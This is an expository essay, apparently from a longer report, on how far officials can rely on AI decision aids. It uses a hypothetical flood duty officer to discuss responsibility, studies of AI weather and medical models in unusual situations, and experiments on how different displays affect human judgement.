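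The duty is modest. Courts leave an authority to decide how far to inquire, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether that standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it is, because information about a system's reliability becomes more central to a rational decision as an authority relies on the system more. Agencies can't yet treat this argument about how courts should apply the duty as settled law. A ruling that a decision was unlawful would also come too late for anyone whose home had flooded, and it would not settle whether the officer was negligent.

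### Restoring control and sharing responsibility

Better design could restore some of the officer's control. Miller's evaluative AI shows evidence for and against each option, so the officer at least has something to check. The ideas Green considers worth testing include offering support without specific recommendations and asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

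But weighing evidence takes longer than reading a recommendation. If the agency installs such a display and still has one officer watch nine rivers, the officer may have no more control than before and be easier to blame. The log will record that the crucial gauge reading was on the screen, but it may not record that the officer had only seven minutes to find it.

Other people can supply most of what the officer lacks, and they can share the responsibility if they fail to:

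| What the officer needs | Who can supply it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the aid's limits | Developer | The highest flow the model can predict |
| Time | Manager who sets the rota | A second officer when heavy rain is likely |
| Access to evidence | Developer and buyer | A contract that requires original reports on the screen |
| A feasible alternative | Agency and emergency services | Wardens and buses on standby |
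| Authority to refuse | Senior managers | Reviews that treat overrides and followed forecasts alike |

Technology companies can also use contracts to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a British parliamentary report, found that they have far too much freedom to do this, and it recommends placing responsibility with those best able to prevent harm. For a hidden ceiling in a flood model, the party best able to prevent harm would usually be the developer, unless the agency knew about the ceiling and didn't tell its officers.

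Before the agency buys the tool, Green would require it to justify the purchase in writing and show by experiment that its staff can oversee the tool and make better decisions with it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the tool. Where the evidence is missing, he would usually have people decide without the tool.

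That default could lead to more harm while the agency waits for proof. In the duty officer's example, a perfect switch did better than the officer working alone, and so did the aid alone unless errors on unusual nights were very harmful. Observing enough severe floods could also take years, so the agency would have to rely on simulations of nights that nobody has seen.

Sharing responsibility among many people can also leave nobody answerable, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls the problem of "many hands". Giving people specific duties reduces that risk. For example, if a manager must call in a second officer when rainfall exceeds a stated level, the manager can't later say that staffing was everyone's concern.

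Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation machine to give patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that these reports came nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. An inquiry into a flood will usually start sooner and under more pressure. The agency can help the inquiry by recording what the officer's screen showed, how many rivers the officer was watching, and which calls went unanswered.

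## Whether automated predictions fail in unusual situations

Much of the case for withholding forecasts or dropping recommendations depends on the aid's 60% error rate on unusual nights, a number invented for the duty officer's example. If real aids do better than people in unusual situations, an agency that withholds the forecast on those nights will make things worse.

Weather forecasting is the best test of whether automated predictions fail in unusual situations, because instruments record what happened after every forecast and researchers can compare two very different kinds of model. AI models learn patterns from past weather, while physics-based models calculate how the atmosphere will change, using equations that still apply on a day hotter than any before it.

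### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected temperature and wind records set on land in 2018 and 2020, using ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on a global grid. For each grid cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017, the years that supplied nearly all of the AI models' training data. Any later value beyond those limits counted as a record, so an unusually mild day in January could qualify, as could a heatwave in July. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. A single heatwave can account for many heat records because it covers many cells.

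The AI models were GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei, and Fuxi, from a team in Shanghai. Zhang and colleagues compared them with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Across all the weather of 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). Its advantage was largest at short lead times and shrank beyond five days. The results for 2018 showed the same pattern.

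The AI models' errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Their forecasts were too low on record hot days and too high on record cold days, as if they were capped near the most extreme value in the training data. If a model could never forecast more than an old record of 35°C, it would be at least 1 degree too low on a day of 36°C and at least 4 degrees too low on a day of 39°C. The real limit was less strict, but the effect was similar. HRES had a nearly constant error on cold records and only a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind.

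The AI models also predicted too few records, and they tended to miss the same ones. If an officer had seen three of them agree, that would therefore have been weaker evidence than it seemed, and a physics-based forecast would have been a better check than another AI model.

In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, said that accurate forecasts are "most needed" in the run-up to such records because they trigger early warnings. He called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. Leonardo Olivetti, who studies AI forecasting and was not involved in the work, noted that the three AI models belong to an older generation.

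### Why one number comes out too low

All three are point forecasts, which give a single value. A probabilistic forecast gives a range of values with probabilities, usually from an ensemble of many model runs. The difference between the two types matters most when forecasting extremes.

Take a night when the river has an 80% chance of peaking at 3.5 metres and a 20% chance of peaking at 5 metres. Developers usually train a point forecast to make its average squared error as small as possible, and the value that does this is the average:

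0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.8 metres

The river will not peak at the forecast 3.8 metres, whether or not it floods. The forecast is below the 4-metre warning level, although there is a one-in-five chance of a serious flood. It is 1.2 metres too low when the river floods and 0.3 metres too high when it doesn't, and over many such nights these errors cancel out. A researcher who looked only at the floods would conclude that the model always forecasts too low, even though its odds are exactly right.

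Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that this accounts for much of the earlier result. GraphCast and the other two models estimate an average, while HRES is a single physical simulation, so nothing pulls it towards the middle of the possible outcomes. Wessel and colleagues consider it fairer to compare probabilistic forecasts with each other.

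Wessel and colleagues did this for temperatures over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. The AI models were GenCast and FGN, both from Google DeepMind, and the physics-based forecast was the European Centre's ensemble of 50 runs. They also tested a statistically corrected version of the ensemble, because weather services usually make such a correction before using one. A record was again a value above the local maximum for 1979 to 2017.

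| Forecast | Heat records hotter than every run | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| European ensemble | 39–45% | – |
| European ensemble, corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 21% |
| FGN | 9–17% | 24% |

The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability of a record and *o* is 1 if the record happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and the improvements are relative to the uncorrected European ensemble. On record days, the average of the AI runs was typically off by 1.4 to 2.9 degrees, depending on the lead time, compared with 2.8 to 4.1 degrees for the European ensemble.

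FGN's probabilities were also more trustworthy. About 97 records happened for every 100 that they implied. The European ensemble implied too few records, with about 148 happening for every 100 implied, while its corrected version implied too many, with only about 72 happening. On 19 July 2022, the temperature in London was higher than all 50 European runs had predicted even 12 hours earlier, but the AI models, especially GenCast, still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

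These results depend partly on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the European Centre's own estimate of conditions at the start of each HRES forecast. That estimate contains 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. When checked against ERA5, the AI models were neither consistently better nor consistently worse. They did better again when checked against readings from 5,778 weather stations, though by a smaller margin. About half of the station records were hotter than every AI run, while 62–63% were hotter than every run of the European ensemble.

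Both studies can be right because they tested different models. Zhang and colleagues found that an older generation of point forecasts did worse than HRES on records, while Wessel and colleagues found that newer probabilistic models did better than the European ensemble on record heat. An officer who had only the earlier models should have distrusted a reassuring forecast on a day that might set a record.

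But the pull towards the average probably does not explain all of HRES's advantage. Suppose a forecast in the river example picks one of the two outcomes at random, using the correct odds. On nights when the river reaches 5 metres, it would still predict 3.5 metres four times out of five. Its root-mean-square error on those nights would be 1.34 metres, slightly worse than the 1.2 metres of the average. A single run therefore does not predict extremes better just because it isn't an average. HRES must have had either better information about the records or a general tendency to predict extremes, and such a tendency looks like skill when a study counts only extremes.

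Zhang and colleagues checked for such a bias by selecting cases in which the forecasts themselves exceeded the old record. HRES still did better, though there were far fewer cases. However, Wessel and colleagues cite two recent studies in which statistically corrected AI point forecasts contained more information about extremes than physics-based ones did. It is still unclear which older model's forecasts contained more information about the records, but this matters less now that better AI models exist.

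The newer result covers one year and one variable. Wessel and colleagues did not test cold or wind records, and they say their findings do not rule out limits on how far AI models can extrapolate beyond their training data. The European Centre has since increased its ensemble's resolution.

Neither study tested rainfall forecasts, which matter most to a flood officer. Zhang and colleagues left rain out because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases, though they mention one case of unprecedented rain, in Dubai in 2024, that GraphCast predicted well. Even a perfect rain forecast has to go through a river model, and the neural network for rivers that Baste and colleagues tested also had an upper limit on the flows it could predict.

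### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather that sets a local record may still resemble weather from elsewhere in a global model's training data. London's temperatures in July 2022 were unprecedented there but would be unremarkable in southern Spain, so an AI model trained on data from the whole world has many examples of such heat. A harder test is to remove every comparable example from the training data.

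Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, an AI weather model that needs little enough computing power to train many times. They trained one version on all the weather from 1979 to 2015, and another after removing every moment that included a cyclone of roughly category 3 or above. This removed a quarter of the data, so they trained a third version with a quarter removed at random but all the strong cyclones kept. Then they tested the three versions on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that were category 5, the strongest category.

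The versions with strong cyclones in their training data forecast the storms fairly well but made them somewhat too weak, while the version trained without such cyclones failed. Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day in 2023, but every forecast from this version had the storm weakening at first and then recovering slowly. The central pressure, which is lower in stronger storms, never fell below 980 hectopascals in its five-day forecasts. It fell below 970, the study's threshold for category 5, in almost all the forecasts from the other two versions. When started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, the failed version predicted that the storm would weaken.

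A buyer could not have seen the problem in the usual scores, because all three versions were about equally accurate on global weather, weak cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. Sun and colleagues also stress that the forecasts gave no sign of being wrong. An emergency manager relying on these forecasts would have prepared for a moderate category 3 storm when a category 5 was coming.

They trained two more versions, one on data without strong North Atlantic cyclones and one on data without strong western Pacific cyclones. Each did much better on strong cyclones in its missing region than the version trained with no strong cyclones. Examples from elsewhere help if the weather works in the same way. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, even though their central pressures were just as low, because different processes drive them.

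For the duty officer, this suggests training a river model on many valleys, because a record flood in one may resemble an ordinary flood in another. This doesn't guarantee good predictions, since Baste and colleagues' network was trained on many catchments and still had an upper limit on what it could predict.

FourCastNet is an older model that gives one forecast at a time, and no one has repeated the experiment with GenCast or FGN. Sun and colleagues expect similar results because newer models learn in much the same way, but they call the wider implications speculative. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check by comparing the newer models with the European ensemble on cyclones of all strengths, without removing anything from the training data. For 90% of the 41 storms that could be scored in 2025, FGN gave a higher probability than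 the ensemble to the places where the storm went. But FGN and GenCast both forecast peak winds that were too weak, and the ensemble's wind forecasts were more accurate.

Some of this weakness may come from the training data. ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds, and the intensities that FGN and GenCast forecast resemble ERA5's, even though their developers later adjusted both models using better data. A model trained on data that understates peak winds would forecast winds that are too weak, even if it could otherwise predict extremes well. Whatever the cause, an emergency manager would find FGN a better guide to which stretch of coast to evacuate but a worse guide to how strong the wind will be there.

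Automated predictions can also fail in rare events when all the inputs are within the range of the training data. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined storm paths from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted the paths better overall than physics-based models, but worse for the few storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Averaging may again be part of the reason. If a storm might either continue straight or turn north, the average path runs between the two, where the storm is unlikely to go.

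### Very hard medical cases

Weather researchers compare models with each other, while medical researchers more often compare an aid with the people who would otherwise decide. The newest medical results favour the aid by a wide margin.

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study of the diagnostic system MAI-DxO in *Science*, which the company announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system works in steps, as a doctor does, while most medical AI models take all of a patient's information at once. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it simulates a panel of clinical experts who choose what to ask and which tests to order, and updates its hypotheses as the results come in.

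The test used 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published for doctors to learn from. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier account of the project, describes the set-up. A separate language model, the "Gatekeeper", has access to the full case and gives a finding only when the doctor or AI system asks for it. If a requested test is not in the published case, the Gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case. The doctor or AI system decides when to stop and commit to a diagnosis.

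According to a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), the system was right on 83% of the cases. General physicians were right on 36% when they could use textbooks and search the internet, and on 22% when they couldn't. On more typical cases, taken from emergency admissions in the United States, the system was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

The system led the physicians by 47 percentage points on the very hard cases and by 33 on the typical ones, because the physicians did worse on the harder set and the system did not. The comparison is rough, since the two sets differ in other ways, but the result is the opposite of the duty officer's example, where the aid loses its lead on unusual nights.

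The reason may be that these cases are rare for the doctor but less rare for the aid. A general physician may meet a particular disease once in a career, or never, while the medical literature contains many descriptions of it, and language models learn from large amounts of text. Someone also had to solve each case before the journal could publish it, so the correct answer was a disease that medicine already recognised. In the valley, the model has only three severe floods to learn from, and the officer may have seen one. A hard published case is therefore unusual only in the first of the three senses, rarity, and only for the doctor. An agency can learn little from such cases about a new disease or a record flood.

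박 also reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the physicians in the study were generalists, while in a real hospital specialists or a team would handle cases this hard. The objection is a good reason not to say that the system beats medicine as a whole, but it has less force at a small hospital at night, where a generalist may be the only doctor.

The advantage was smaller in a second comparison. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI model diagnosed emergency patients from their medical profiles and histories. The model was correct or close to correct in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. Both studies used cases on paper or on a screen. Microsoft has now started a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

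### Altered cases and changed hospitals

A model can do well on hard cases and still go wrong on easy ones that someone has changed slightly. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, describes an experiment at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas. The researchers took real emergency records from two American hospitals and paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, but only one of whom later got worse. They asked AI models which patient to treat first, then changed one detail of the record. In 221,556 tests, a stigmatising detail led the models to give lower priority to some of the patients who later got worse.

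None of these patients was unusual in any of the three senses. The models seem to have given weight to a detail that was a poor indicator of how ill the patient was, much as the weaker bail judges did with out-of-state addresses. The study was meant to test whether AI tools share the blind spots of human staff, so the fair comparison is with nurses and doctors reading the same altered records.

In 2025, Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in multiple-choice medical questions with "none of the other answers". All six language models they tested scored lower, by about 9 to almost 40 percentage points, and the two models designed to reason step by step lost the least. Those models are now well out of date, so the size of the losses is weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful because it can distinguish a model that works out an answer from one that recognises a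 familiar question.

The clearest example of changed conditions comes from April 2020, when the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a program that warned staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Finlayson and colleagues explained in 2021 that the program was producing false alerts because COVID-19 had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. Patients' fevers were well within the range of the past data, but they no longer indicated bacterial sepsis in the same way. The hospital's staff could see why because they knew there was a pandemic, and the program had no input for it.

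A current language model might predict better if the case notes mentioned the new disease. But someone would have to know about the change and write it down, and perhaps nobody has done so in the first weeks of an epidemic, or after builders have paved a field upstream.

Weather studies can't fill this gap. A warmer climate makes record heat more common, but the laws of physics that connect today's atmosphere to tomorrow's stay the same. A sepsis program can't rely on a fixed relation like this, and a river model can't either when people change the land.

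### The aid and the person available

The evidence differs a good deal between the three kinds of unusual situation:

| Kind of situation | Test | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, but with similar cases in the data | Very hard published diagnoses | General physicians | Aid much better |
| Rare, but with similar cases in the data | Typhoons that turn suddenly | Physics-based models | Older AI model worse |
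| Outside the range of local data | Record heat, cold and wind | One physics-based forecast | Older AI models worse |
| Outside the range of local data | Record heat | Physics-based ensemble | Newer AI models better |
| Outside the range of all the data | Category 5 cyclones, with strong ones removed from training | Same model with full training data | Failed |
| Changed conditions | Sepsis alerts during COVID-19 | No direct comparison | Hospital switched the program off |

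The claim that automated predictions fail in unusual situations is therefore too broad. They can be most useful when a case is rare for the person but similar cases exist in the aid's data. The concern is much more justified when no similar case exists anywhere, or when the old cases have become misleading.

This affects the proposal that an aid should hand unusual cases over to a person. If the aid errs on 17% of rare cases and the person on 64%, as in Microsoft's test, handing over 10 of them adds 4.7 errors on average. At the 100 units per error used for the duty officer, that is 470 units of extra loss. A detector that flagged every case rare in one hospital's records would withhold help from the patients who needed it most. A better detector would check whether the aid's training data contain similar cases from elsewhere.

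The third column of the table matters as much as the fourth. None of the weather studies compared a model with a human forecaster working alone. When an AI model does worse than HRES on a record, it is sensible to use HRES as well, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. The result doesn't show that the officer should ignore both and rely on judgement. An agency can only choose among the forecasts and people it has, so it is more useful to compare FGN with those alternatives than with perfection. FGN completely missed between 9% and 17% of heat records, meaning that every one of its runs was too cool, while the uncorrected European ensemble missed 39–45%.

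Nobody has yet made the comparison that would settle whether a duty officer's error rate in a record flood is lower than the aid's. An agency could adapt Sun and colleagues' method by removing the worst floods from a river model's training data, retraining the model, and using it to forecast those floods. Officers who had not worked during them could estimate the peaks from the same rainfall and gauge readings. One valley has too few severe floods for this test, but several hundred valleys would have enough.

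## Whether people decide better with alternatives than with one recommendation

After an agency chooses its forecasts, it must decide what to show on the officer's screen. The case for showing alternatives depends on claims about how people reason. Several research groups have tested those claims since 2024, most of them using volunteers and short puzzles.

### What a misleading prediction does to capable people

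A single answer does the most harm when it misleads people who would have managed without it. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, published in full in *npj Digital Medicine*. Each participant reviewed 10 past intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Everyone saw the patient's vital signs and lab results. In some conditions they also saw an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, notes marking the relevant data, or both.

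Participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when given the most correct predictions, and 96% to 120% worse when given the most misleading ones.

These percentages compare nurses' performance with AI to their performance without it. Good performance meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others, not the number of right answers. A fall of more than 100% makes sense if performance is the gap between the two kinds of rating. Suppose nurses without AI give emergency patients an average concern rating of 7 and the others 4, a gap of 3. If misleading predictions change the averages to 4.6 and 5.2, the gap becomes −0.6, which is 120% lower, and the nurses are now more concerned about the non-emergency patients. Morey and colleagues report this kind of reversal, with nurses consistently mistaking emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

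The nurses could have handled many of these cases alone. The algorithm struggled with some that they found easy without AI, and when they saw its predictions, they got those wrong too. Notes on the data did little to help when shown beside a prediction, even one the data did not support. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo blames the prediction's display, a solid red bar that "swept everything else away". Notes shown without a prediction did less harm than predictions when misleading and helped less when correct.

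An average can hide the harm that the duty officer's aid does on unusual nights. As a rough illustration using the midpoints of these ranges, suppose every correct forecast improves the officer's performance by 60% and every wrong one reduces it by 108%. The aid is wrong on 5% of ordinary nights, so performance improves by about 52% on average across those nights. It is wrong on 60% of unusual nights, so performance falls by about 41% on average across those. Averaged over all 1,010 nights, the aid still appears to improve performance by about 51%.

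Morey and colleagues object to averages for this reason. Their method, Joint Activity Testing, measures how people perform with an aid on cases where it does well, moderately and badly, and examines each group of cases separately. According to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), they concluded from the nurse experiment that evaluations must at least test people and AI together and include the full range of AI performance. The method is slower and more expensive than testing software alone. The experiment included only 12 licensed nurses, so it provides little evidence about how experienced staff would have done.

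Smith, McCoy and Layton found a similar problem in 1997, when they asked aviation professionals to plan routes around bad weather using one of three versions of a planning tool. In the least automated version, people sketched their own routes and the tool worked out the consequences. In the most automated, the tool suggested a route without being asked. When that suggestion was poor, people who saw it were more likely to choose a poor route.

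### Starting from the person's own answer

A critic, which comments on a plan the person has already made, should reduce this danger. In the 1990s, Guerlain and colleagues tested one with blood-bank technologists identifying antibodies in patients' blood. The program checked their work as they went and pointed out likely mistakes. Technologists who used it made fewer errors than those who worked without its comments, including on a case that the program's knowledge did not fully cover. This result is encouraging for unusual situations, but it comes from only one such case.

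A recommendation can also work as criticism if it comes after the person has formed a view. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI support with experts trained to make decisions about life-saving interventions. A summary of the patient's information did not significantly improve their diagnoses compared with no AI, but the same kind of summary with recommendations did. The paper suggests that people in a hurry look for evidence that supports their first idea and can find it in a summary, whereas a recommendation that conflicts with that idea makes them reconsider.

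This complicates Miller's argument, since he wants aids to drop recommendations to prevent fixation. If an officer has already decided to wait, a recommendation to warn the riverside now may be the only alternative they seriously consider. But these experts had the training to reject a bad recommendation, and the study tested only one way of summarising information. A display that gave reasons against the person's first idea might have worked just as well.

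### Evidence for and against each option

Two experiments in 2024 tested the central feature of evaluative AI and reached different results. Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether the price of each of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, was low, medium or high. Participants saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location, and divided 100 points among the three prices to show how likely they thought each was. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

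One group saw the model's prediction with the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third saw evidence for and against all three prices, also without a prediction.

| What people saw | Brier score (lower is better) | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 0.290 | 74% | 18% | 17.9 |
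| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 0.295 | 54% | 41% | 18.6 |
| Evidence for all three prices | 0.267 | 53% | 24% | 18.1 |

People who saw evidence for every price had the best scores and took no longer. But they rejected more of the model's correct answers than people who saw its prediction, so the benefit depends on how often the model is wrong. Showing all the evidence raised the error rate by 6.6 percentage points when the model was right, and lowered agreement with the model by 20.6 points when it was wrong. Even if that entire drop in agreement had become correct answers, showing all the evidence would produce more correct answers than showing the prediction only if the model were wrong more than about 24% of the time.

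The duty officer's aid is wrong far less than half the time on ordinary nights and far more than half the time on unusual ones. If officers responded as these participants did, showing evidence for every option would add about 52.5 errors on 1,000 ordinary nights and prevent at most 0.97 on the 10 unusual ones. The display would be worthwhile only if an error on an unusual night were more than about 54 times as harmful as one on an ordinary night. The example assumes it is 100 times as harmful, so the display would be worthwhile by a modest margin. The real margin might differ because people may trust an aid more if it is usually right than if it is wrong half the time.

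Le and colleagues also asked a separate group of 95 people to explain their choices. People who saw evidence for all three prices could often tell that two were almost equally likely. But they were misled when all the evidence pointed to the wrong price. For one expensive house, every participant with this display chose the medium price, because the evidence for it was entirely positive. The same could happen in record rain, since a model that produces a bad forecast from past data will also produce bad evidence from that data.

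*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no significant benefit. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, using 20 facts about each stranger, such as age, education and working hours. Participants could earn up to £6 extra for accurate estimates. In the condition closest to Miller's proposal, they had to press buttons to see the evidence for and against a high income.

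People who had to use buttons to see the evidence had the worst average Brier score, 0.230 (lower is better). Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. People with no AI scored 0.200, those who saw all the evidence without having to ask scored 0.185, and those who saw only a recommendation scored 0.173. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. Only 63% of the people with buttons opened both kinds of evidence every time.

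The evidence may have been less useful here than it was for house prices for several reasons. The task had only two possible answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other, and people had no third possibility to discover. The simple statistical model was also not clearly better than the participants. It gave the wrong answer a probability above 50% for 5 of the 20 strangers, or 25%. That is close to 24%, where figures from Le and colleagues suggest the two designs would do about equally well.

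Miller's proposal assumes that people have expertise in the task, but neither experiment tested such people. Le and colleagues, unlike Kornowicz, did not include a group without AI, so their result shows that evidence for every price was better than the other two displays, but not that it was better than no AI help.

### Similar accuracy with different errors

People using two different displays can be about equally accurate but make different mistakes. Benk and Miller (2026) looked for this in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* using signal detection theory, which separately measures how well people distinguish two situations and how much evidence they need before saying yes. Miller also proposed evaluative AI.

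The method starts with two rates. For flood warnings, the hit rate *H* is the share of floods before which the officer warns, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of dry nights on which the officer warns. A function called *Z* converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The two measures are

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

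c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well people distinguish floods from dry nights, and the criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence they need before they warn. An officer who warns before 84% of floods and on 16% of dry nights has a d′ of 2 and a *c* of 0. Another who warns before 93% of floods and on 31% of dry nights also has a d′ of about 2, but a *c* of about −0.5. The two officers distinguish floods from dry nights about equally well, but the second needs less evidence to warn.

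Benk and Miller gave 290 people in Britain puzzles of 16 words, some of them misleading, and asked whether the words contained a particular theme. Participants did 10 puzzles with feedback and then 10 without. The AI's answers came from GPT-4 and were right 70% of the time. One group had no AI, and another explored evidence without a recommendation. The other three groups saw a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools to explore other interpretations.

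Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But all three groups with recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence than people without AI. Their criterion was lower by 0.19 with a recommendation alone, 0.21 when it came with tools to explore other interpretations, and 0.34 when it came with an explanation. For people who had AI but no recommendation, it was only 0.09 lower, which could be chance. People who knew more about the task were more sensitive, but their criterion was no different.

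A shift of 0.34 can matter a good deal. The baseline criterion (*c*) was 1.16, so people were reluctant to accept a theme. With a d′ of 1, someone at that baseline would find about 25% of the real themes and accept 5% of the false ones. Lowering *c* by 0.34 would raise these rates to about 37% and 9%.

Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias and argue that people who oversee AI need a stable threshold. But if missed floods do far more harm than false alarms, an agency might want a display that lowers the threshold, so that reluctant officers warn sooner. The danger is that the agency might not know the threshold had moved, because officers could be right on the same share of nights as before.

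The reported tests also do not show that the designs differ from each other, because they compare each design with having no AI. One design differed significantly from that control group and the other did not, but the gap between a plain recommendation (−0.19) and no recommendation (−0.09) is only 0.10.

### Narrowing what a person can choose

In the experiments described above, people had to work out when to trust the aid. Another approach avoids this by making them choose from a short list of answers, called a prediction set. Kornowicz cites a 2024 experiment by Cresswell and colleagues in which prediction sets helped people classify images more accurately. In other classification systems, people must choose from the set, and those using these systems have done better than either people or the classifier alone.

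In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) extended this idea from single answers to a series of actions. They tested it with a game in which players fight a wildfire on a grid of 100 forest tiles. Each turn, the player puts out the fire in one burning tile, and then the fire may spread to nearby healthy tiles. A tile burns out by itself after three turns. The score is the number of healthy tiles left at the end.

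The system builds the player's list, called an action set, as follows:

1. An AI agent that has learned the game gives every available action a value, based on how well it expects the game to go afterwards.
2. The system rescales the values so that the best action has a value of 1 and the worst has 0.
3. It adds a small random amount, *W*, to every value except the best.
4. It keeps the best action and every other action *a* for which value(*a*) + *W* ≥ 1 − ε.

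The number ε, between 0 and 1, controls how much freedom the player has. The player can choose any action at ε = 1, but only what the AI would do at ε = 0 with a very small *W*. Suppose the duty officer can warn the riverside, warn the whole valley, wait an hour or wait until morning, and these actions have values of 1, 0.95, 0.6 and 0. If we ignore *W*, an ε of 0.1 leaves only the two warnings.

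To find the best ε, the developers compare the scores of people playing under different values. They try a value in the middle of each part of the range, drop the parts that do clearly worse, and divide the rest again. This works because the average score changes smoothly with ε. The random *W* is there to keep it smooth, since without it a tiny change in ε could suddenly add or remove an action.

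In the experiment, 1,600 participants each played 10 games with several values of ε. With the best value, around 0.1, people lost about 30% fewer tiles to fire than people playing without help, counting later losses slightly less. They also did 2.3% better than the AI alone, a small but statistically significant gain that came from their own judgement. Most of the 30% came from ruling out bad moves, since the AI alone was already much better than unaided players.

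That last gain is still notable. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people given selective advice only roughly matched the algorithm. Here, people beat the AI without having to know when it was wrong, because they chose among actions it rated close to its best. Overruling it therefore did little harm.

This strength becomes a weakness if the AI misjudges the situation and gives the right action a low value, because the list then leaves that action out and the person cannot choose it. The experiment did not include fires that were unusual for the AI, which had learned from 150,000 simulated games of the same kind that people then played. The duty officer alone errs on 40% of unusual nights. If the list leaves out the right action on more than 40% of those nights, the officer must do worse on them with the list than without it, however well they choose from it.

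Straitouri and colleagues point out that their method should do at least as well on average as the person or the AI alone, because the search can always choose to give the person full freedom or none. But that holds only for the mix of cases used in the search. If 99% of the nights are ordinary and all errors count equally, the search will choose an ε that suits ordinary nights. An agency could give unusual nights more weight, but it would need a simulator to produce enough of them. One run of the search in the paper had a budget of 30,000 games.

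The system also uses the same ε in every situation. Straitouri and colleagues suggest letting it vary. An agency could then widen the list when rainfall exceeds anything on record, so that the officer has all the options on the nights when the AI's values are least reliable. This would not help with newly paved fields. The officer might also need a way to reopen the full list after a warden's call, but would then have to judge when to overrule the aid again.

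### Pilots and a factor the aid ignores

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) studied diversions, in which pilots have to choose another airport because of an emergency or a closure. They assigned 32 professional pilots to four versions of an aid, eight to each, and included a problem that the aid could not detect. All four versions showed nearby airports on a map and in a table, with details such as the weather and the fuel that would remain.

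The first version recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. The second gave "continuous support", marking possible problems such as a wet runway at nearby airports throughout the flight, but never recommended an airport. The third combined the two, and the fourth had no AI.

The pilots flew three scenarios in a simulator. In the first, an engine failed, and the aid recommended a sensible airport. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, and the aid recommended Casablanca, although pilots in an earlier discussion had preferred Faro or Tenerife. In the third, Hamburg airport closed, and the aid recommended Hanover. That looked reasonable, but the aid did not take into account that other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert there. In the real event behind the scenario, Hanover had filled up.

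Continuous support led pilots to think more about factors outside the system, and pilots who had both continuous support and recommendations decided faster. One likely reason is that they had started planning early. In the medical emergency, five of the eight pilots with continuous support alone used a plan they had prepared before anything went wrong.

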